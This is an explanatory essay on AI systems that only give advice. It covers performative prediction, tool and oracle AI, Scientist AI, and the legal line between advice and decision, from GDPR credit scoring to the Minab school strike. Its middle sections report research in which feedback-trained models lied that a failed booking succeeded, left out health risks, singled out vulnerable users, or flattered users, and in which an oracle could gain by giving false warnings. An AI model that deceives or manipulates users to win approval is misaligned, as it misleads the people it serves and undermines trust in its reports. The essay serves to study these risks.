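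Advice can leave every customer better off and the supplier worse off. If a good assistant reduces each customer's typical error from $1,000 to $400 but raises the correlation between customers' errors from 0 to 0.5, the error in the supplier's total income grows from $10,000 to about $28,400. A customer comparing its own results before and after would see only that its error had shrunk.

Even weak persuasion can matter when many people take advice from the same model. A shift of one percentage point hardly matters for a single person, and small influences from many different sources tend to cancel out, but a one-point shift in the same direction among millions of voters could decide a close election. Relying on the same model also helps fraudsters, because a forged invoice that gets past one firm's assistant will probably get past every other assistant that runs on that model.

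Research hasn't settled how uniform models are in practice. One agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs, which suggests a high correlation, and the researchers warn that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) found that five leading models had consistent preferences between organisations and that their donation advice followed those preferences. A charity that one of these models ranks low could lose donations from everyone who asks that model for advice.

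Alizadeh and colleagues found much more variety. They ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on data that 73 human research teams had already analysed. Codex used about as many different methods as the human teams. Claude Code tried an average of 53 specifications per run, nearly three times as many as Codex. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams.

The two findings may be compatible. Alizadeh and colleagues counted many detailed decisions in a long, open-ended analysis, whereas the 91% refers to five choices between two options each. An agent could vary the details while always making the same main choices. Even in the Alizadeh study, where decisions varied more, both agents departed from the human teams in the same direction on a combined measure of support for social policy, apparently because they built the measure more uniformly. If that pattern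 is common, a firm that switches to another company's model would get less of a second opinion than it might expect.

Human advisers share errors too. Accountants, for example, read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. Nobody has measured `ρ` for people and for models across a range of everyday decisions, so it isn't clear how much AI advice has raised it.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

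Experiments show what advice can do under chosen conditions, but not how often it goes wrong in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. An automated system rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, lead them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values.

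Severe potential was rare, appearing in about one conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some of these, Claude wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users apparently sent unchanged. Claude had no access to anyone's phone, so users had to act on its recommendations themselves.

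These rates describe potential effects, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did afterwards or would have done without the advice. The method could also miss influence like that in the trial with analysts, where each piece of advice was honest and reasonable. For example, it would probably not count an invoice assistant that always favours suppliers with discounts.

If a popular chatbot handled 100 million conversations a day, a problem that occurred in one in 1,300 would affect about 77,000 of them. Users also gave higher ratings on average to conversations with greater potential for these harms, so a company that relied on ratings to find bad advice could overlook some of the worst of it.

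## Whether an AI that only answers can still pursue a goal

Many worries about advanced AI concern systems that pursue a goal by acting on the world. One proposed solution is to build systems that only answer questions and leave every action to people. Such a system could still make mistakes, but supposedly it would have no reason to mislead anyone. Whether it has such a reason depends mostly on what its developers reward in training, and much less on whether it can take actions such as transferring money.

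### Tool AI and oracle AI

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) made the best-known case for this proposal. Karnofsky, who then co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent. He suggested "tool AI" as a safer alternative, with Google Maps as the model. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. In his account, a tool and an agent do the same calculation and differ only in what follows:

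| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action scores best on some measure | Calculate which action scores best on some measure |
| 2 | Explain the result to the user | Carry out the action |

Arrangements A and C differ in the same way. Karnofsky argued that neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but we would have no reason to expect it to deceive us deliberately.

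In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied a similar idea, an "oracle AI" that only answers questions. They found that even this raises considerable problems of control. Karnofsky thought that they had assumed an agent locked in a box, with goals that its builders must contain, and that a tool has no such goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that "explain the result" is much harder to specify than it sounds. A chess computer's move can rest on billions of possible continuations, so any explanation a person can read leaves out almost all of them. The program needs some criterion for choosing what to include. If it chooses the sentences that lead to the best result once the user has read them, it can end up choosing a false one. Suppose the best result is the fewest overdue invoices at the end of the month. Telling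 the bookkeeper that the bank will freeze the account on Friday might get every overdue invoice paid, so the lie would score higher than an honest list.

Karnofsky's distinction holds up against this objection if the effect on the reader plays no part in how the system explains its advice. Google Maps comes close to meeting this condition because engineers designed the display separately from the route calculation. In a language model, the same trained network produces both the advice and its wording, so the two steps are hard to separate.

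### Forecasts that change what they predict

Rewarding a system only for accuracy may not avoid the problem, even though a lie would lower its score, because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Researchers call this performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, such effects occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people.

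Suppose a widely trusted AI forecasts what share of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings this week. All customers have the same amount in the bank, which holds enough cash to pay 30% of them. Whatever the forecast, 5% will withdraw because they need the money, and 10% will leave it there. The other 85% will withdraw only if the forecast is above 30%, because they would then expect the bank to run out of cash.

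| Forecast | Customers who withdraw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Correct, and the bank survives |
| 20% | 5% | Wrong |
| 50% | 90% | Wrong |
| 90% | 90% | Correct, and the bank fails |

Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer 5% to 90%. An auditor who compared the forecast with the outcome would find a perfect match either way.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern believed that effects like this made reliable economic forecasts impossible, according to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023). Later scholars answered that at least one forecast will match the outcome it causes if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. For example, if an app predicts `F` cars on a bridge and `1,200 − F` cars then cross, because a higher forecast keeps more drivers away, a forecast of 600 comes true. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*,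 proved that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, however they influence the data, but showed that these predictions are often undesirable.

Machine learning normally assumes that the data stay the same whatever the model predicts. Developers look for the model settings `θ` with the lowest expected loss, or average error, on a fixed distribution of data `D`. Perdomo and colleagues replace `D` with `D(θ)`, the data that result when people act on the model's predictions:

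`ordinary risk(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D`

`performative risk(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)`

`Z` is a case and its outcome, such as a borrower and whether they default. `θ` now affects both the data and the predictions, so a model can reduce its loss by predicting better or by making people easier to predict.

One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a biased coin, shows the difference if we apply it to a group of risky borrowers and add numbers. Suppose the forecast affects their chance of default like this:

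`actual chance = 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5)`

| Forecast | Actual chance of default | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.740 | 0.194 |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.188 |
| 0.83 | 0.766 | 0.183 |

A bank that starts with a forecast of 0.70 finds that 74% of these borrowers default. If it retrains the model on each new set of results, the forecast moves to 0.74, then 0.748, and settles at 0.75, where it matches the default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable. The exaggerated forecast of 0.83 still has a lower average error, because it pushes more borrowers into default and outcomes are easier to predict as the default rate gets closer to 100%.

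Ordinary retraining wouldn't find that forecast, because it treats the latest data as given. But if the bank tried many models and kept whichever had the lowest error once in use, its forecasts would drift towards 0.83. Both procedures use the same scoring rule, but only the second rewards a model for its influence on borrowers.

### Training that rewards changing the user

Recommendation systems offer a similar opportunity. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a system whose developers measure how well it predicts clicks. It can improve by learning what its users like, but also by changing their tastes or driving away the users who are hardest to predict.

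Suppose the vendor trains the invoice assistant to get as many recommendations accepted as possible. The bookkeeper accepts 60% of recommendations to pay on the due date and 40% of those to pay early. After a month of messages about missed discounts, she would spend the following month accepting 90% of recommendations to pay early.

| January's advice | Acceptance in January | Best possible acceptance in February | Total |
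|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on the due date | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Pay early | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Training that counts only the current month favours the due date. Training that counts both months equally favours early payment, which lowers acceptance in January but raises it by more in February. Early payment does better whenever February counts for more than two-thirds as much as January. Over a full year, the totals would be 7.2 for the due date and 10.3 for early payment. The assistant can alter her preferences without anyone programming it to do so or knowing that it does.

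Krueger and colleagues found that training a system only on immediate results can fail to stop it from pursuing later ones if developers change the training method, even if they keep the same measure of success. In one experiment, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so predicting zero for both minimized the immediate error. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round. A program could therefore accept a larger error now to reduce its errors later.

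With ordinary training, programs almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the weakest 20% with copies of the strongest. Programs in large populations often learned to do it, because those that had made their own future easier were less likely to be replaced.

In a simulated news service, the same addition made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The researchers built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the experiment shows how training can exploit that influence but doesn't measure how strong it is among real readers. They also tried moving programs between copies of the environment so that no program would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well for the number task but not for the news service.

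In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried penalising the influence directly. They estimated how users' tastes would have developed with random recommendations and treated those changes as safe. Their penalty measures how much more users value the chosen items with their new tastes than they would have with the safe tastes. If we take the bookkeeper's January preferences as the safe ones, early payment in February gets a penalty of 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5. That reduces the total from 1.3 to 0.8, so the assistant does better by leaving her preferences alone.

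In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on their measure than a short-sighted one. The short-sighted recommender still scored 40% worse than one with the penalty, so a system can push people's tastes in an unwanted direction without any incentive to do so.

A penalty on changing people's minds also discourages good arguments. If the firm loses money by ignoring discounts, the bookkeeper's new preference is an improvement, and the assistant should be able to explain why. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless systems.

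### Language models trained on approval

A recommender has to choose from existing items, but a language model can write whatever gets approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

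In another setting, the model only gave advice. Simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it at first and then gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to try it. It had no tool that could affect them, so it raised its ratings entirely through what they did after reading its answers.

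The researchers then made only 2% of users in a therapy-like setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave everyone else normal advice. Someone reading 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the behaviour, although it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

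Williams and colleagues concede that some of their simulated users were unrealistic. But a real product had a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had weakened the training signal that limited flattery. The update had looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in trials with a small number of users.

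Later in 2025, Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Real users can also rate harmful advice favorably, as they did in the study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude.

The evidence is stronger for short-term manipulation than for long-term plans like the one in the two-month example. Training that rewards one agreeable reply at a time is enough to explain GPT-4o's flattery. But companies also want customers to keep coming back, and training a model on subscription renewals would reward effects that build up over months.

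### Rewarding the answers that nobody reads

In 2017, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to remove the reward for influence. Their "counterfactual oracle" works like this:

1. Someone asks a question, and the oracle produces an answer.
2. The software decides at random whether to hide the answer, for example one time in a hundred.
3. If it hides the answer, nobody reads it. The software later compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
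4. If it shows the answer, people can use it, but the oracle gets no reward.

An answer can therefore earn a reward only when it couldn't have influenced anyone, so the best policy is always to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. In the bank example, 5% of customers withdraw when they see no forecast, so the oracle's best answer is now 5%, and publishing it doesn't cause a run.

Hospitals have a related problem with software that predicts which patients will deteriorate, because staff use the warnings to prevent deterioration. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes such models as predicting the risk patients would face without the system. Suppose 40 of 100 patients would deteriorate without the warnings, but staff use them to prevent this in 30. The hospital's new records would show that only 10 deteriorated. A model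 retrained on those records would rate similar patients as low-risk, and staff might withdraw the care that had kept them well.

With Armstrong and O'Rorke's method, the software hides some answers that people need, which could be serious in an emergency. It also learns slowly. If it hides 1% of its answers, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers.

A more basic limitation is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This is useful for warnings, such as an estimate of how many people a flood would affect if nobody prepared for it, but much less useful for advice. The oracle can predict which suppliers will complain if the bookkeeper sees no forecast, but it can't learn from hidden answers what would happen if she followed its recommendation.

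Hiding one answer also isn't enough if people can read the same answer elsewhere. If a thousand copies of the oracle forecast the bank run and only one answer is hidden, customers will react to the other 999. A forecast of 90% could then come true and earn a reward again.

Armstrong and O'Rorke also suggested limiting how much information an oracle can transmit. If it can only choose from 1,000 answers that people wrote beforehand, each choice conveys about 10 bits, far too little to compose a persuasive message. But somebody has to think of the right answer first, and the oracle could still choose a harmful answer if the list contains one.

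### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a much more ambitious answering system called Scientist AI. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very few affordances and no goals.

It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories about what caused the available data and weigh how plausible each theory is. An inference machine would use these theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. For a suspicious invoice, the bookkeeper might ask how likely it is that the new account belongs to the supplier, and get the answer 12%.

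The system also has to distinguish a fact from somebody's claim about it. A model that imitates text learns that people write "our bank details have changed". Scientist AI would treat that sentence as evidence and estimate how likely it is that the details have changed.

Bengio and colleagues want to prevent goals from developing mainly by leaving the system no choice about its output. Each question should have one correct probability under the world model, and training should reward only that answer. The system would have no persistent goals, and its training objective wouldn't depend on what its answers cause in the world. Training therefore wouldn't reward it for choosing a different answer because of its effect on the reader.

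The bank run shows why this isn't sufficient. If customers will read the forecast, 5% and 90% are both correct, so the system can choose between them and still be accurate. Bengio and colleagues' solution resembles the counterfactual oracle: they would ask for predictions about an imagined world where Scientist AI doesn't exist or doesn't affect anything, which again gives a single answer.

They also describe other ways for agency to return:

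- A real neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and its errors could leave some freedom in the output.
- A question with contradictory conditions may have several possible answers.
- A small change in training can introduce a preference. For example, a classifier has one if its developers give one category twice as much weight as another.
- A user can repeatedly ask what an agent would do, carry out the answer and report the result.

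Another copy of Scientist AI could estimate the probability that an answer would cause harm and withhold the answer if that probability exceeds a set threshold. The same method could check the actions of ordinary agents. Bengio and colleagues say that the checker must be at least as capable as the system it checks, and that preventing misuse also requires laws and international agreements.

Their paper is a research plan, and its strongest safety guarantees apply only as computing power grows without limit. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit developing the idea, with about $30 million in donations. In the short term, the plan is to adapt an existing model to estimate the risks of an agent's actions. Companies already use classifiers for similar work, such as the one that reviews commands in Claude Code, but without the theoretical guarantees that Bengio and colleagues want.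 The more distinctive part is to train a system from scratch to estimate probabilities instead of imitating or pleasing people.

### Economic pressure towards agents

Even if someone builds a safe adviser, customers may prefer an agent. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people want, for example, to arrive without having to drive, rather than to get good directions.

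Gwern's economic argument is that a person who approves every action becomes the bottleneck. If a person accounts for a share `h` of the time that a task takes, and the AI's share becomes `s` times faster, the whole task speeds up by:

`speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)`

Suppose the bookkeeper's decision takes half the time needed for each payment. An assistant that works ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and even an infinitely fast one could only double the speed. As the AI improves, the firm gains more by removing the bookkeeper, even if this leads to somewhat more mistakes.

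Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from and which information to collect. An agent that investigates a suspicious invoice can look for the original contract, while a tool has to work with the documents it receives. An agent can also choose to only answer, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool if it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

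Karnofsky had already answered part of this argument by suggesting that a tool could recommend which information to collect next, and that people could let it collect more by itself once its suggestions had proved safe. Another reply is that language models acquire much of their ability by predicting existing text, without taking actions. Companies have since added extensive reinforcement learning to improve their models' reasoning and tool use, which favours Gwern's view.

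A tool might even recommend becoming an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong points out that when someone asks an AI for the best plan, the AI is one of the resources available to carry it out. If the firm's owner asks how to avoid late fees, the most effective answer may be to give the assistant access to the firm's bank account. The assistant could recommend this without any desire for power, simply because it is correct advice.

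Developers have in any case chosen to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes this to business incentives and user demand. In 2012, Karnofsky considered the possibility that developers would release agents to outrace their competitors. He thought such developers would be ignoring ordinary caution and probably wouldn't use better safety theory either, so the appropriate response was to stop them from launching unsafe agents. The argument has some force, but acting on it now would mean stopping most of the industry.

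Users can also turn an adviser into an agent by building the loop that Bengio and colleagues warn about. If the firm's owner writes a script that sends each recommendation from the assistant in arrangement A straight to the bank, the firm has arrangement C. The vendor hasn't changed anything and can still truthfully say that its product only gives advice.

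## How law and regulators separate advice from decision

A vendor whose product only gives advice may still come under rules written for decisions. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can be a decision, even though the company that calculates it does not lend money. Lawmakers and officials elsewhere use different tests. In Britain, the test is what a person contributed to the decision. For American medical software, it is whether a doctor can check the reasons for its recommendation, and in Pentagon weapons policy, it is who selects the target.

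### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions for this right to apply: the decision must be about an individual, rest solely on automated processing, and have legal effects or significantly affect the person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented.

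If an employee makes the final decision, the second condition seems to fail. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions. Its software estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan, and banks use the resulting score. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* summarises the case. A consumer who was refused credit because of a score asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind it and to erase data. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. After the regional data protection authority declined to act, the consumer sued. A court in Wiesbaden then asked the EU Court of Justice whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

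In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 GDPR. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that software alone had produced the score. The score also significantly affected the consumer, because a low one led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (judgment quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*).

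The judges also considered treating the score as mere preparation for the decision. The bank's refusal would then be the only decision, and Article 22 wouldn't apply if an employee had made it. The bank also couldn't explain the score, because it didn't have the formula. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's warning that treating the score this way would create a gap in legal protection.

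Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the ruling extends Article 22 to companies that supply scores. But whether a score counts as a decision now depends on how the supplier's customer uses it. A score is a decision if a bank refuses nearly everyone below a threshold, but may not be if the bank treats it as one of ten considerations. The Court didn't set a percentage for how often a customer must follow the score before it counts as a decision.

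A high refusal rate also shows that decisions usually agree with the score, but not how often the score changed them. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 90 of those 95 without the score, because of missed payments, the score changed the result for only five people. If they would have refused 30, it changed the result for 65.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 as a list of situations in which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so courts would still have to determine when a score counts as a decision.

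### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If an employee clicks through recommended refusals without reading them, the decisions still count as solely automated. European regulators had already interpreted the EU text in much the same way, but the UK Act makes this explicit. It also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

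On the facts of the SCHUFA case, the UK test applies first to the bank, because it depends on what the bank's loan officer contributed. The EU ruling applies to SCHUFA, which has the formula and can explain it. UK courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

The Act also relaxed the rules on significant automated decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these decisions were generally prohibited, with exceptions, but have been permitted with safeguards since 5 February 2026. Organisations must give people information about such a decision and let them respond to it, contest it and have a person intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. While the bill was in Parliament, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that most people would lose their right not to have computers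 make significant decisions about them. An appeal helps only those who notice the mistake and have time to fight it, though a careful appeal may protect people better than a careless check beforehand.

The word "meaningful" is open to interpretation. The Act's part on *Data protection and privacy* lets ministers specify cases in which human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful, and the UK's data regulator opened a consultation on its guidance in March 2026. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, says that review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". Planting known errors would be a better test of such review than counting how often reviewers overturn a recommendation.

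### Recommendations in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act explicitly covers systems that give advice. Article 3 defines an AI system partly as one that generates outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence physical or virtual environments. All three versions of the invoice assistant fit this definition. However, the strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and ranking job applicants, but not paying suppliers.

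Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications.
- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
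- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

The exemption never applies if the system profiles people. Software that translates job applications might qualify, but software that ranks applicants by their characteristics wouldn't, even if a manager makes every hiring decision.

A program that summarises applications is harder to classify. It performs a preparatory task, but its summary may leave out the one qualification that would have changed the manager's mind. The condition about material influence should exclude such a program from the exemption if the omission matters. However, the provider makes the first assessment and may never see how managers use the summaries.

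Article 14 requires systems that remain high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and reject its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions particularly in connection with systems that give recommendations. The Act thus acknowledges that advice can weaken human oversight. But awareness is a modest remedy, since students in Skitka's experiment who had learned about these errors still made many of them.

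For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A second person didn't help in Skitka's experiment, so the benefit may depend on whether the two really work independently.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that EU safety law already covers.

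### Medical advice that a doctor can check

The US Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a professional's decision and display or analyse medical information, but it can't process medical images or certain other signals. It must also be intended to let professionals independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* gives the full wording.

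A program might, for example, suggest a blood thinner and show the patient's test results and the guideline behind the suggestion. A program that looks for tumours in mammograms doesn't qualify, even if it explains its results well.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency applies the exemption. The FDA issued it on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January. Previously, exempt software had to offer a list of options. According to Hooper Lundy, a health law firm, the FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Vendors therefore don't have to add poor options just to make a list, but the change also removes a prompt for doctors to compare alternatives.

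In its guidance, the FDA considers that software for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review, although it hasn't defined "time-critical", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA also considers how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't address software that advises patients directly, which the statutory exemption wouldn't cover anyway because it requires a health professional.

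The exemption's main weakness is that it concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, not whether they do it. A doctor may never open the guideline that the software provides. In Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' screening experiment, adding written reasons didn't improve decisions. Those screeners weren't doctors, but the result is a reason to test whether doctors use the information or merely find it reassuring.

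### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing arrangements in which doctors gradually step back from approving an AI system's decisions. In January, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) introduced the first pilot, in which the system renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Responding to concerns from the state's medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) said that physicians were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. If the system proves safe, they will instead review prescriptions soon after it issues them. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and later a random sample of about 10%.

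On 5 October 2026, a pilot with Nolla Health went further by letting an AI issue new prescriptions, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The system treats acne and can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments from a short list.

| Company | Approval before issue | Review after issue | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 renewals per drug class | Soon after issue | Random sample of about 10% |
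| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |

All three pilots move from arrangement B to arrangement C on the basis of evidence, which most firms don't do when they switch off approval prompts. For Legion Health's pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI and physicians to agree on more than 98% of requests in the first stage and more than 99% in the second. That allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests and nine in 1,000.

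These samples can reveal common faults but not rare ones. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 90% chance that none of the first 100 is. Later, in a 10% sample, nine out of ten dangerous prescriptions go unreviewed. Agreement rates may also overstate the system's accuracy if physicians see its answer before forming their own. Nolla's short list of treatments also limits the harm an error can do. An inappropriate acne cream can still irritate someone's skin, but the system can't prescribe an opioid at any stage.

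### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) separates weapons by who selects the target. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A third kind can act alone, but an operator watches it and can stop it.

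The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which a commander might exercise by deciding when and where to launch a weapon. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that the directive requires a person to approve every attack.

Two problems make the categories hard to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a drone, the Altius, that could arguably find and attack targets alone but whose operators reportedly make the final decision. As with the invoice assistant, changing the procedure can change the category even when the technology stays the same. The article also describes a hypothetical swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, it isn't clear whether the original decision to attack the formation still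 allows the swarm to hunt them one by one.

In a 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version yet.

The definitions cover the weapon and its operator, but not where the operator got the target. Every missile can therefore still count as semi-autonomous even if software proposes a thousand targets a day.

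### The dispute over Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. The UN mission and anonymous US officials have attributed the strike to the United States. President Trump blamed Iran in March and later said that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

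The argument about AI concerns Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls it a decision-support program. In terms of the invoice example, people approve what Maven proposes.

The most detailed account comes from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who spoke to Bloomberg. According to the summary in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. An analyst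 had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but the analyst's notes were in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

The officials also described pressures that had little to do with software. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to confirm each one. The US Central Command team that works to prevent civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site.

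Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding weaknesses in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added features that recheck intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. These additions suggest that software could have performed a check that some users wrongly assumed was already there, though they don't show that Maven malfunctioned.

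Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people for the strike. The article points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that, in his own assessment, a person had made the final decision.

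Anthropic's role is also disputed. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a report that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets during the attacks on Iran. But *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Asser Institute) cites New York Times reporting that Claude wasn't necessarily involved in the school strike. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

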